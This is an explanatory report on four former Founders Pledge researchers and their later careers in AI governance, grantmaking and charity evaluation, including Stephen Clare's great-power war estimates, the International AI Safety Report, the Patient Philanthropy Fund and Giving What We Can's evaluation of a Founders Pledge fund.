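# Former Founders Pledge researchers and their later work in effective altruism and AI risk

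## What is Founders Pledge, and which of its researchers have moved on?

Founders Pledge is a charity whose members, all entrepreneurs, promise to give away part of what they make when they sell shares in their companies. It employs a small team of researchers to work out where that money would do the most good. Several of those researchers have since left for jobs in AI governance, grantmaking and the promotion of effective giving. One former employee directs research at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit that studies AI policy and trains people for it. Another is chief executive of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Much of this work is part of effective altruism or close to it. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others.

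### The charity and its money

According to Founders Pledge's *A committed community*, the idea dates from 2014, when David Goldberg and the rest of the founding team kept meeting entrepreneurs who wanted to give but lacked the time, resources and guidance to do it well. The charity launched in 2015 out of Founders Forum, a European network of digital and technology entrepreneurs. Joining is free. An early Founders Pledge job advertisement described the pledge as a legally binding commitment by each member to give a percentage of their personal proceeds when their shares turn into cash.

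Members pay no fees, so donations have to cover the running costs. Members met a little over 45% of operating expenses in 2025. Some of the rest has come from effective altruist funders. According to a short history on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, the charity had received over $8.7 million by May 2022 from Open Philanthropy, a large funder renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and nearly $720,000 from Effective Altruism Funds.

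As of October 2026, Founders Pledge counts over 2,300 members in more than 50 countries, who have pledged more than $13.6 billion and donated over $2 billion. Its *Who we are* gives the January 2025 figures as 2,000 members, $10 billion pledged and $1 billion donated, so the total donated has roughly doubled in under two years. Most of the pledged money has not yet been donated, as one would expect, since pledges fall due only when a founder sells.

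Neither total is a good measure of the researchers' influence, because members can give to any charity. A better measure is the money given to organisations that Founders Pledge had itself identified as high-impact. *10 of Founders Pledge's biggest grants*, by Yang, who handles communications for the research team, puts this at over $323 million in ten years. In April 2025, at about the same point, Founders Pledge gave total donations as over $1.5 billion. The two figures may not cover quite the same gifts, but they suggest that roughly a fifth of the money went to those organisations.

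### What the researchers produce

Members take the pledge first and decide where to give later. The research team works on that later decision, according to Founders Pledge's *Our approach to charity*. Founders Pledge's *Our methodology* describes how researchers first compare problems by scale (how big the problem is, or how many lives it affects), tractability (whether anyone has a proven or plausible way to solve it) and neglectedness (how much funding it already gets). They then look for the best solutions to the problems that rate well on these criteria, using randomised controlled trials, cost-effectiveness analysis, Bayesian inference and judgemental forecasts. Finally, they assess particular organisations and recommend the ones that pass Founders Pledge's impact benchmarks.

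Founders Pledge makes this effort because it believes the top charities working on a given problem can be 10, 100 or sometimes 1,000 times as effective as the rest. If that is even roughly right, donors can do more good by choosing better charities than by giving more. Founders Pledge is also neutral between causes, and considers people alive today, future generations and animals all morally important. Its small research team has therefore had to form views on salt iodisation, energy technology and nuclear war, and a researcher who joins may work on almost any problem.

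Founders Pledge's researchers write reports on whole problems, recommend individual charities, and advise the charity's own pooled funds. In one report, for example, they concluded that escalation after deterrence has failed was among the most significant sources of nuclear risk, and that few funders were paying for work on it. In 2023, Founders Pledge committed $2.5 million to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, for a three-year project modelled on the report's findings.

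Founders Pledge was already giving advice when it opened two funds in 2020, one for global health and development and one for climate change. In 2021 it added the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests donations for the long term, potentially for centuries, and spends them when its managers find an unusually good opportunity. The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund (GCR Fund) followed in 2022, to reduce risks of severe harm worldwide, such as those from advanced AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war.

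Founders Pledge's ten-year review, *Our unique ingredients*, reports 14 research team members, 179 top charities and projects identified, and $41.3 million granted through the funds. The amount granted is about an eighth of Yang's $323 million, so most of the researchers' influence seems to have come through advice to individual donors, who did not have to follow it.

### Who counts as a former researcher

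A former researcher is someone who held a research post on the Founders Pledge staff and has left it. Advisers and outside partners don't count, even if they work closely with the charity.

Founders Pledge's staff pages can stay online after people leave, so they are weak evidence that someone still works there. The next employer's biography is a better guide. Founders Pledge's *Christian Ruhl* page still lists Ruhl as Global Catastrophic Risks Lead, but Ruhl joined Open Philanthropy in June 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Christian Ruhl* page, which lists the Founders Pledge posts as past ones.

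Those biographies also have gaps. Giving What We Can's *Sjir Hoeijmakers* page is the fullest, with a title, subjects and dates. Clare's own EA Forum profile, *Stephen Clare*, gives the title of Applied Researcher but no dates, and it predates Clare's latest job, which is listed on GovAI's *Team* page. John Halstead's entry has the weakest support of the four. GovAI's *John Halstead* page lists Founders Pledge among his past employers but doesn't describe his work there, so that part of his row is blank. The table includes him because his current post is prominent.

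| Name | Post and subject at Founders Pledge | Later employers | Latest known role | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Clare | Applied Researcher; great power conflict | Forethought Foundation; Center for International Governance Innovation; GovAI | Lead Writer of the next International AI Safety Report; GovAI affiliate | GovAI, 2026 |
| John Halstead | Post and subject not given | GovAI; also the Forethought Foundation, order not given | Director of Research, GovAI | GovAI, 2026 |
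| Sjir Hoeijmakers | Senior Researcher; women's empowerment, subjective well-being, the timing of giving | Giving What We Can, from August 2022 | Chief executive since November 2024 | Giving What We Can, undated |
| Christian Ruhl | Researcher, later Global Catastrophic Risks Lead and manager of the GCR Fund; great power conflict, weapons of mass destruction | Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy), from June 2025 | Associate Program Officer, Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness | Coefficient Giving, undated, but under the name it took in November 2025 |

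Ruhl's first title at Open Philanthropy was Senior Program Associate in biosecurity, according to its older *Christian Ruhl* page. Clare was a Research Manager at GovAI before becoming an affiliate there, according to its *Stephen Clare* page.

Their backgrounds before Founders Pledge varied widely, and none of their biographies mentions an earlier job devoted to AI. Clare had been a programme analyst for the United Nations Development Programme. Halstead has a doctorate in political philosophy from Oxford and once worked for a television company. Hoeijmakers helped Dutch municipalities set up experiments with elements of a basic income, and crowdfunded his own income during that time. Ruhl, who had written a dissertation on early modern submarines, came closest to working on AI. He managed a programme on power, technology and governance at Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's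 global affairs think tank, before joining Founders Pledge in November 2021.

Clare says he sent almost 30 applications after his master's degree. GovAI, which later hired him, and Open Philanthropy were among the organisations that turned him down. He accepted an offer from Founders Pledge. He thought its application process was probably somewhat less competitive than the others, but he rated its research team as very strong and suspected that he was better off there at that stage of his career.

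The table lists only four people, although Founders Pledge has been doing research for about a decade. No official list of former staff was found, so the table favours people with prominent later posts, whose new employers publish biographies. It could easily omit someone who left for a company, a civil service job or a doctorate. It therefore can't be used to estimate what share of the team went into AI.

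There is no confirmation that two other researchers, Tom Barnes and Rosie Bettle, have left. Barnes joined as a Researcher in September 2021 and went on secondment to the UK government in 2024 as an expert in AI policy, according to Founders Pledge's *Tom Barnes* page. People on secondment normally keep their original job, so on this evidence Barnes hasn't left. Bettle's undated forum profile, *Rosie_Bettle*, describes a current post as an applied researcher in global health and development. The profile may be out of date, but there's no sign of a later employer.

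### Two likely mistakes

Clare wrote a problem profile on war between great powers for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to work on pressing world problems. Its problem profiles are long articles that assess how pressing a problem is and how a reader might work on it. People often connect Clare with the organisation, but he was not an employee. The EA Forum's *Great power conflict* topic lists a summary of the profile that he posted in July 2023. That September, the 80,000 Hours podcast released a reading of the full profile, *Great power conflict (Article)* (2023), with notes that credit Clare as writer and narrator.

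Clare, who wrote 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, does not appear to have been on the organisation's staff. His own profile lists his earlier employers, and 80,000 Hours is not among them. He is also absent from the staff, directors and external advisers on its *Meet the team* page, though this is weaker evidence because a current page can't rule out a past job. Readers could easily take him for staff because the notes call the article "our" problem profile, and the article uses "we" for the organisation's views as well as "I" for the writer's own estimates. Its reading list includes a report on great power conflict that Clare wrote for Founders Pledge, his former employer, and two reports by Ruhl.

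Daniel Privitera could also be mistaken for a former Founders Pledge researcher, because he has a page on the charity's team site and was lead writer of the first International AI Safety Report, and Clare now has the equivalent job on the next edition. The report is a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Privitera's Founders Pledge page describes him as founder and Executive Director of the KIRA Center, an independent AI policy nonprofit in Berlin, and mentions no research post at Founders Pledge, past or present. He is also not among the leaders, trustees, directors and advisers that the charity listed in October 2026. It is unclear why he has a page there, though he may have some advisory or partner role.

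## Which former researchers now work on AI governance, and what do they do?

Stephen Clare and John Halstead are the two former researchers known to work on AI governance. Clare spent several years estimating the risk of war between great powers before he became a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report. Halstead was GovAI's Director of Research as of November 2026.

### Clare's route from war to AI

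Clare's reports at Founders Pledge include *Compassion in World Farming USA* (2020), about a farm animal charity. His 2021 *Great power conflict report* shaped his later career. He wrote it for donors who wanted to make war between the most powerful countries less likely or less damaging. He counted the United States, China and probably India as great powers because of the size of their economies, and Russia because of its nuclear arsenal and its willingness to use force abroad.

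In that report Clare traced five routes from international tension to global catastrophe: a failure to cooperate on shared problems, a technological disaster, nuclear war, a permanent totalitarian regime, and a war that leaves humanity too weak to survive a later disaster. The first two don't require a war. He then estimated the probability of each step in each route. By his estimates, most of the risk came from failures of cooperation and from emerging technologies such as advanced AI. These probabilities were subjective, and he had few other estimates to check them against, so the result is best read as an informed judgement.

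It did affect his advice, though. Nuclear issues already had more funders, so Clare steered donors towards research and diplomacy on emerging technologies. He was especially keen on Track II diplomacy, in which scientists, businesspeople and other unofficial representatives of rival countries meet to discuss shared problems. (The GCR Fund later helped pay for Founders Pledge's grant for such talks on AI between the US and China.)

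Clare next worked at the Forethought Foundation. According to his own profile, he was a research fellow there and worked with the philosopher Will MacAskill on *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's book about our obligations to future generations. He also kept working on the war estimates.

### How likely is a great power war?

*How likely is World War III?* (Clare, 2022), an essay that Founders Pledge supported in its research phase, gives the fullest version of the calculation. Great powers have fought each other about twice a century over the last 500 years, which implies roughly a 2% chance of war each year. If the risk has stayed at that level, getting from 1945 to 2022 without such a war would be lucky but not astonishingly so, with a probability of 0.98 to the power of 77, or about 21%.

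The alternative is that nuclear deterrence, trade and international institutions have made these wars rarer. Clare assumed that this would cut the risk by 80%, to 0.4% a year, in which case 77 years of peace had about a 73% chance. Before taking the long peace into account, he gave the constant-risk view 65% of his confidence and the lower-risk view 35%. He then updated with Bayes' rule, which shifts confidence towards whichever view made the evidence more likely:

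(0.65 × 0.21) ÷ (0.65 × 0.21 + 0.35 × 0.73) ≈ 0.35

So the weights swap, and the constant-risk view gets 35%. Over the next 77 years, that view implies a 79% chance of war and the other about 27%, for a weighted average of 45%.

Clare varied his starting weights and found that the answer stayed between 35% and 55%. The assumed 80% cut matters at least as much, since the same arithmetic gives about 65% with a 50% cut and about 29% with a 95% cut. Great power wars are too rare for us to tell from history which cut is right.

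In his 2023 problem profile for 80,000 Hours, Clare noted that this method implies a 22% chance of war by 2050. His own forecast was about one in three. He had also looked at Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, where the median date for the next great power war was 2048. That implies roughly even odds by mid-century, although the Metaculus question defined war more loosely. When Clare summarised the profile on the EA Forum that July, he gave a 30–40% chance of direct conflict before 2050 and a 10% chance of a war one could reasonably call World War III. The Metaculus forecast for the latter was 20%.

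"One in three" appears in both the 2021 report and the 2023 profile but means something quite different in each.

| Work | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Pledge, 2021 | War on the scale of World War II or larger | About 100 years | About one in three |
| Clare, 2022 | Any great power war | To 2100 | 45% |
| Clare, 2022 | War as bad as World War II or worse | To 2100 | Around 10% |
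| Clare, 2022 | Extinction-level war | To 2100 | About 1% |
| Clare, 2023 | Direct great power conflict | To 2050 | 30–40% |
| Clare, 2023 | World War III | To 2050 | 10% |
| 80,000 Hours, 2023 | Extinction-level war | This century | 0.025–1% |
| 80,000 Hours, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused directly by war | Next 100 years | 0.05–2% |

In 2021, Clare's one-in-three estimate was for a war at least as bad as World War II, but in the profile it is for any conflict between great powers with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. Clare's estimate for very large wars fell substantially between 2021 and 2022.

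### Could a war end civilisation?

An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or lasting damage to humanity's long-term prospects. Clare's high-end estimate comes from the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who fitted a statistical curve to battle deaths in wars since 1816, most of which were small, though a few were enormous. If the curve also holds for wars larger than any yet seen, any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone. Fifty wars in a century would then carry about a 1.5% risk of extinction.

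In 2022 Clare relied heavily on this model. He doubled the risk per war to account for civilian deaths, made some allowance for war having become rarer, and estimated the risk at about 1% by 2100. A year later, in the 80,000 Hours profile, he trusted the model less because an extinction-level war would have to be more than 100 times larger than World War II, and national leaders would have overwhelming reasons to stop before everyone was dead.

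Clare reached his low-end estimate by adding up the risks from five sources. 80,000 Hours had put the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons at about 0.01% over the next century, and Clare guessed that half of this, 0.005%, came from escalation in a major conflict. He assigned the same 0.005% each to bioweapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional war, for a total of 0.025%, or one in 4,000. The estimate is very rough, because the nuclear figure is a guess and he reused it for the other four.

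That left him with an extinction risk of 0.025% to 1%. A smaller war could also do permanent harm, by collapsing civilisation or by putting an authoritarian alliance in charge of the world's institutions. Clare thought this might add about the same amount of risk, so he doubled both ends and got 0.05% to 2%. The top of the range is 40 times the bottom, and I wouldn't treat either end as firm.

Others thought the 2022 estimate of about 1% was too high. Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of extinction from war this century at 0.1%, within Clare's 2023 range. Another critic fitted 111 curves to past war deaths and arrived at a risk of about one in 15 trillion per year. Clare accepted that his 2022 estimates had been too high, but replied that a figure that small couldn't be right for a world with more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Nobody has data on wars of this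 size, so the answer depends almost entirely on the choice of curve.

Clare did become more worried about how large a war could get. He and a co-author had once speculated that wars much larger than World War II were even less likely than the statistical models implied. By 2023 he gave that idea little weight, and thought a modern world war could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people.

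### Why he put AI first

Despite these numbers, Clare didn't advise most readers to work on preventing war. In the 80,000 Hours profile, he estimated that about 13,000 people in the US government, think tanks and universities already worked on the most relevant issues, compared with an earlier estimate of 400 people working on existential risks from AI. It is also hard to know what to recommend. For instance, scholars of international relations disagree about when deterrence works, and a larger nuclear arsenal may make war less likely but worse if it happens.

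Clare compared reducing tension between great powers with working on one specific risk. Reducing tension would lower five risks at once: conventional war, nuclear war, bioweapons, AI and future weapons. But he guessed that it was at least ten times harder to reduce the chance of conflict by a given amount than to reduce one specific risk by the same amount. Five times the benefit at ten times the difficulty is half the value, so a reader would need to be two or three times better suited to work on war for it to be the better choice. This result depends on the factor of ten, which Clare said could easily be wrong, and at a factor of four, work on war would be the better choice even without that advantage.

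In 2023, 80,000 Hours rated great power conflict as less pressing than its highest priorities, but it now ranks the issue among the top problems humanity will face as it develops advanced AI. The updated profile has a new section on how AI could cause a war. A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive economic or military lead from AI may be tempted to strike first, or to race ahead and neglect safety. This makes the choice between working on war and working on AI less sharp, and Clare had already written that people who understood both were badly needed.

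Clare next worked at the Center for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, on the creation of international institutions to manage advanced AI. He later became a research manager at GovAI, where he co-wrote a report on why and how countries might share the benefits of advanced AI.

### Pausing AI as bad politics

In October 2023 Clare joined a debate among people worried about AI over whether to campaign for a halt to its development. Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, compared the campaigners with opponents of housebuilding. Britain's most effective anti-housebuilding group, he wrote, calls itself the Campaign to Protect Rural England and doesn't ask for an end to housebuilding. Instead, it helped to shape a planning system in which developers need permission, which is often slow and comes with onerous conditions.

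Clare wanted something similar for AI. Companies would have to prove that a new model was safe before releasing it, and perhaps before training it. They would face independent audits, ethics reviews and public reports on risk, and might have to compensate people who lost their livelihoods. Far fewer politicians would want to argue against safety than against a ban.

In the first version of the post, Clare added that if these demands stopped developers from building AI systems for a while, that would be because they couldn't build them without hurting people. This sounds a lot like asking for a pause without calling it one. He revised the post the next day in response to feedback, dropping a demand for environmental assessments and saying more plainly that he wanted AI progress to continue safely. The change helps his case, because opponents can easily attack a campaign that seems to be hiding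 its real aim.

The best reply is that the softer demand may not be enough. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, written in 2026 against a later critic of pausing, argues that people call for a pause precisely because they think the milder proposals are inadequate. This argument creates a dilemma for Clare. If nobody yet knows how to prove that an advanced model is safe, a strict regulator would have to refuse permission, resulting in a pause, while a lenient one would accept weaker evidence, and the public might believe that someone had dealt with the danger.

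Commenters on Clare's post also doubted his reading of politics. One credited demands like Extinction Rebellion's, that Britain reach net-zero emissions by 2025, with making the 2050 target look moderate. Another cited polling that showed a pause on AI research was not unpopular, with 51% in favor and 25% opposed, although more people (70%) supported Clare's option of regulating AI roughly as the US regulates drugs.

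Events since then have partly favoured him. In 2026 Leicht repeated the charge that pausing was bad policy and worse politics in *Press Play To Continue*, but he wrote it because the idea had gained support. Demonstrations had grown, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. A contributor to *What happens after we stop AI* still thought "Stop AI" was a weak message because it offers voters nothing to look forward to.

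The US government's actions were closer to Clare's proposal. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #77* that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, at the government's request, so that officials could assess what it could do. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two models over national security concerns. These case-by-case interventions fell well short of a general duty to prove safety. Still, Clare was more right about what governments would be willing to do than about how little support a pause could attract.

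### Writing the International AI Safety Report

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), published on 3 February 2026, lists two lead writers, Clare and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria, above the people who led individual chapters. The order suggests that the two were responsible for the whole text. Clare is listed as "Independent", with no mention of GovAI.

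He did not have sole control over the report's content. More than 100 experts contributed, and according to Bengio (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they collectively had full discretion over the content under Bengio's leadership as chair. The UK government commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute housed the secretariat, which gave operational support, according to a press release from the Office of the Chair, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in a November 2025 interim update that the panel provided only technical feedback. On this account, governments could comment on drafts through their nominees but had no veto.

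Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape* (2026) lists rapid gains in mathematics, coding and autonomous work among the report's main findings. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the November update found that the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, but that it was uncertain how well the frameworks worked in practice. That falls short of the proof of safety Clare had wanted from companies two years earlier.

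The job is quite unlike his work at Founders Pledge, where he put probabilities on catastrophes and told donors what to fund. The 2026 report reviews what AI can do, what risks it poses and what safeguards exist, but makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes. Clare's interest in AI and international cooperation carried over from 2021, but he had much less occasion to rank problems and attach a number to each.

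It is unclear whether he will be lead writer again. In November 2026, nine months after the second edition appeared, GovAI still listed him as lead writer for "the next edition". That could mean a third edition, but GovAI may not have updated a line written before February.

### Halstead and GovAI

Halstead commented on drafts of Clare's 2022 essay on World War III before either was at GovAI. According to GovAI, he now researches the misuse of AI and how far cost-benefit analysis can help in designing AI policy. GovAI's biography gives no details of his earlier research, so it is hard to say whether he worked on the same subjects before.

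A cost-benefit analysis of an AI rule compares the rule's cost with the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of that harm. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of an AI-assisted attack that would do $10 trillion of damage. The rule's expected benefits exceed its cost if the chance of such an attack, without the rule, is above 0.02% a year. Charity researchers similarly compare a grant's cost with its expected benefits.

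Nobody knows whether the chance is above 0.02%. Clare's range for the probability of existential catastrophe from war spans a factor of 40, and if the range for AI misuse is equally wide, the same rule could easily appear either well worth its cost or a waste of money. An analyst can still usefully work out how likely an attack would have to be for the rule to be worth it, and then judge whether that likelihood is plausible.

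Halstead and Clare have both done senior work at GovAI, but Halstead is the only one of the roughly 60 staff listed on its team page in November 2026 who is known to have been a Founders Pledge researcher. Clare is an affiliate, which doesn't mean that he still works there, because GovAI's affiliates include people whose main jobs are at Google DeepMind, universities and the UK AI Security Institute.

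## Which former researchers went into grantmaking and charity evaluation?

Sjir Hoeijmakers left Founders Pledge for Giving What We Can, where he set up a programme to assess charity evaluators and is now chief executive. Christian Ruhl left for the biosecurity team at what is now Coefficient Giving. Rosie Bettle almost certainly moved to GiveWell, which evaluates charities that mostly work on global health. In an EA Forum discussion that includes a long reply from Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE, 2024), the researcher who had run Founders Pledge's Global Health and Development Fund wrote that she now worked at GiveWell. Others in the discussion call her Rosie, and Bettle also worked on global health and development, so Bettle's forum profile, which still lists her at Founders Pledge, looks out of date.

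### Whether to give now or later

The most visible result of Hoeijmakers's work at Founders Pledge was the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which grew out of research on when to give. Earlier work on the question by Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, inspired that research. According to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, Hoeijmakers led both the research and the efforts to create the fund.

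Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020) compares giving away $1 million today with putting it in a stock index fund for ten years and giving it away then. The comparison comes down to one multiplication:

Impact of giving in ten years ÷ impact of giving today = financial returns × persistence × change in cost-effectiveness

Persistence accounts for the risk that the money is lost or that its managers drift from the donor's aims. The last factor is how much more or less good a dollar can do in ten years.

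Here is an example with made-up numbers. Investments grow by 5% a year after inflation, so $1 million becomes about $1.63 million. There is a 5% chance that the money ends up doing nothing useful. Meanwhile other donors fund the best projects, and the good that a dollar can do falls by 3% a year, to about 74% of what it was. That gives:

1.629 × 0.95 × 0.737 ≈ 1.14

Waiting does 14% more good than giving now. If opportunities got worse by 6% a year instead, waiting would do 17% less good. The two options do equal good if opportunities get worse by about 4.3% a year.

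Founders Pledge was much more optimistic than this because it expected the best opportunities it could find to improve. It estimated a 70% chance that waiting would do more good than giving now, and that waiting would do nine times as much good on average, with a 90% range from 0.1 to almost 40 times. A minority of very good outcomes raises the average. For instance, a 30% chance of doing half as much good, a 50% chance of doing twice as much and a 20% chance of doing 39 times as much average about nine times as much.

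In this model, waiting is usually better because of stock market returns, but the very good outcomes come mainly from learning. Research on how to help the long-term future was young in 2020, and many of the experts Founders Pledge surveyed saw a meaningful chance that ten more years of it would make giving over ten times as cost-effective. The ninefold figure therefore largely reflects guesses about future discoveries. Founders Pledge acknowledged important limits to its survey and didn't claim to be confident that waiting was better. The advantage was smaller where research was more mature. For donors who want to help people alive today, the average was 2.1, and waiting was better only half the time.

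Another argument for investing is flexibility, since a donor can still give the money next year but can't take back a donation. Founders Pledge thought that even if opportunities got worse on average, a patient donor could "watch then pounce" when an unusually good one came along.

The obvious objection to waiting is that advanced AI may arrive soon, so the good opportunities are here now. The 2020 summary doesn't discuss this, but Founders Pledge quotes one of its donors, Jean-Baptiste Rudelle, making a version of the argument. He said he chose to support the GCR Fund because advanced AI and geopolitical tensions make this decade "uniquely decisive". If there is a 20% chance that in ten years it will be too late for the money to matter, waiting in the example above would do about 9% less good than giving now. With Founders Pledge's ninefold average, the chance would have to be almost 90%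 before giving now did more good. But that average depends on ten years of learning, and donors may not get all ten if AI makes it too late for their money to matter sooner than that.

### A fund that mostly waits

The Patient Philanthropy Fund opened with $1 million after nearly two years of preparation, according to Founders Pledge's launch announcement. By November 2026 it had about $3.2 million invested, in line with its plan to start with a low-fee global stock index fund. Founders Pledge pays the running costs. The fund is due to become an independent charity after ten years or once it reaches $100 million.

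Until an extraordinary opportunity appears, the managers plan to give away less than 1% of the fund each year, mainly to stay in practice. Their three listed grants total just under $10,000. The latest, $5,393 in September 2025, went to METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. It paid for work on the length of tasks AI can complete, which Founders Pledge says will inform decisions about the timing of AI safety work. The managers therefore seem to think the pace of AI should affect when people act, though they evidently don't think it is time to spend the fund.

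Hoeijmakers was a founding member of the management committee. Founders Pledge still listed him as a member in November 2026, but under a job title he had given up two years earlier, so the list may be out of date.

### How to evaluate an evaluator

Hoeijmakers joined Giving What We Can as Director of Research in August 2022 and set up two lines of work there, one of which estimates the organisation's own impact. Its *2023–2024 Impact evaluation* gives a best guess that each dollar the organisation spent caused about six dollars to go to highly effective charities. The estimate is internal and depends on guesses about what donors would otherwise have done.

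The other line of work is evaluating charity evaluators and grantmakers. Giving What We Can's research team is too small to assess charities individually, so it relies on specialists. Before 2023, it chose them largely by reputation. In *Can you do 100x more good?* (2025), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Hoeijmakers argued for outside evaluation because charities get money by persuading donors, and the most persuasive charity may not be the one that helps most. He thought independent evaluators improve those incentives but also need checking, so he wanted them to review each other's work.

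An evaluation starts with a standard list of questions and a request for documents. The researchers then identify the cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their decision, and ask the evaluator and outside experts whether they have picked the right ones. For a grantmaker, a crux might be whether its grading of applications tracks how much good an extra dollar would do. The researchers investigate until they can justify a decision on whether to rely on the evaluator, and share their thinking along the way so the verdict doesn't come as a surprise.

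These checks are fairly quick. In 2024 each took about ten working days of a researcher's time, including planning and correspondence. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) puts the next year's average at about 20 days.

### The verdict on a Founders Pledge fund

Giving What We Can evaluated Founders Pledge's Global Health and Development Fund, which Bettle had run, and decided not to recommend it. The fund aims to make grants that do at least ten times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty. Giving What We Can's *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* (2024) found that the fund's rough calculations didn't reliably show that its grants met this goal. Giving What We Can's researchers also worried about quality after the senior researcher in charge left, because they thought there was too little internal review to make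 up for the loss.

They had checked the calculations behind three of the larger grants and found problems in all three. In one, an extra zero had produced an estimate of 42 times GiveDirectly instead of 12. In another, Founders Pledge had applied a treatment's effect to deaths among all children, though the treatment was only for those above a certain age and most child deaths happen in the first months of life. Correcting this took the grant below the bar. The third relied on a 35% chance that a new technology would be widely adopted. Founders Pledge later cut this to 25% without giving a reason, and the lower figure would have put the original grant below the bar too.

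Founders Pledge's research director replied in the discussion with ACE that he doubted any organisation but GiveWell could pass such a test in global health. The fund often made urgent grants of $50,000 to $200,000 to young organisations, and perfecting those estimates left less time to find other promising groups. He pointed out that several of its grantees had later won GiveWell's support. Bettle accepted that most of the errors were probably hers, but thought the evaluators had given too much weight to three early calculations and too little to the grantees' later achievements.

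Giving What We Can answered that it did not object to rough estimates or to some mistakes. It said it had kept an open mind after finding problems in the first grant, but that finding problems in all three was too many.

A commenter gave a good reason to care about the errors even if they are random. Suppose 100 projects are each worth 10 units, and a hurried evaluator estimates their value with random errors that have a standard deviation of 3. If it funds the 16 projects that score highest, they will all appear to be worth about 13 or more, with an average of around 14.6, though none is better than the rest. A grantmaker that funds whatever scores above a threshold will therefore tend to fund projects it has overestimated. The success of earlier grantees is some evidence that Founders Pledge's choices were better than its calculations, but Bettle's judgement that there had been no clear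 failures so far is not an independent count.

Hoeijmakers had spent part of 2024 as acting and then interim chief executive of Giving What We Can. Kozak, Wilks and colleagues report in *Announcing Sjir Hoeijmakers as the new CEO of Giving What We Can* that its boards voted unanimously to give him the permanent job that November. So he was in a senior position when his organisation evaluated his former employer. The published summary of the 2024 evaluations doesn't mention this or discuss conflicts of interest for any of the evaluators.

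Giving What We Can has said in general terms that some conflicts are nearly unavoidable in such a small field and that it should be open about them. It was open about a much closer tie in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023). Giving What We Can had started that fund and written its publicity. It handed the publicity over partway through the evaluation, then recommended the fund. In the Founders Pledge case the verdict was unfavourable, so it is hard to see any favouritism, but Giving What We Can could easily have added a sentence about Hoeijmakers's old job.

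### What Giving What We Can recommends on AI

Giving What We Can promotes giving across global health, animal welfare and the reduction of catastrophic risks, of which AI is only one. Its *2025 Impact evaluation* counts roughly 20,000 donors and pledgers, who record over $80 million in donations a year. Its pooled fund for catastrophic risks is small by comparison. For mid-2026, its *Risks and Resilience Fund* lists grants totalling roughly $130,000 for each of two recipients.

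Those recipients were the Long-Term Future Fund, run by EA Funds, and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund. Both are closing, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). That leaves Giving What We Can recommending only its own Risks and Resilience Fund for AI and catastrophic risks. It approached eight possible replacements in 2026, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready for evaluation, with results due by December. EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation of its new Transformative AI Fund in early 2027. Until then, Giving What We Can expects to hold back at least some of the donations it has received since October.

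Giving What We Can's donation platform lists the Founders Pledge GCR Fund but no longer recommends it. According to its *Founders Pledge* page on the fund, the recommendation ended when Giving What We Can began recommending only the choices of evaluators it had examined. The Patient Philanthropy Fund was dropped for the same reason, so Hoeijmakers's evaluation programme ended the recommendation of a fund he had helped to create. In 2023 Townsend wrote that Giving What We Can hoped to evaluate the GCR Fund the following year, but three years later it had not done so.

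### Ruhl's route to biosecurity

Ruhl wrote a Cambridge dissertation on Cold War nuclear strategy and kept working on nuclear rivalry at Founders Pledge, where he came to manage the GCR Fund. His main research there included *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*, about the unofficial talks between rival states that Clare had recommended in 2021. A theory of change is a step-by-step account of how an activity should lead to a result.

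Founders Pledge reasons that unofficial participants in nuclear talks can speak candidly about how a crisis might escalate or where command systems are weak. Governments need these conversations but struggle to start them alone. For the talks to prevent a war, though, the participants have to learn something useful, serving officials have to hear about it, and those officials have to act on it. If each step has a 30% chance of success, all three will succeed less than 3% of the time. A cheap grant can still be worth making at those odds, given how bad a nuclear war would be, but the donor may never find out whether it worked.

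The GCR Fund's managers also advised donors who gave their own money directly. In September 2023, donors gave $200,000 on the managers' advice to Pacific Forum, a policy institute, for nuclear talks between the US and China. Founders Pledge lists this alongside a $3 million grant to launch a new organisation and the $2.5 million for the Carnegie Endowment. The three total $5.7 million, more than three times the $1.67 million the fund itself granted in 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025). Ruhl's programme therefore probably had much of its influence through advice.

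Ruhl left in June 2025, and Libbie Prescott later led the programme. His new work in biosecurity overlaps with the GCR Fund's earlier research, which included a guide for philanthropists on catastrophic biological risks. His new employer is one of Founders Pledge's funders, though his biosecurity post gives him no obvious say over grants to his old employer.

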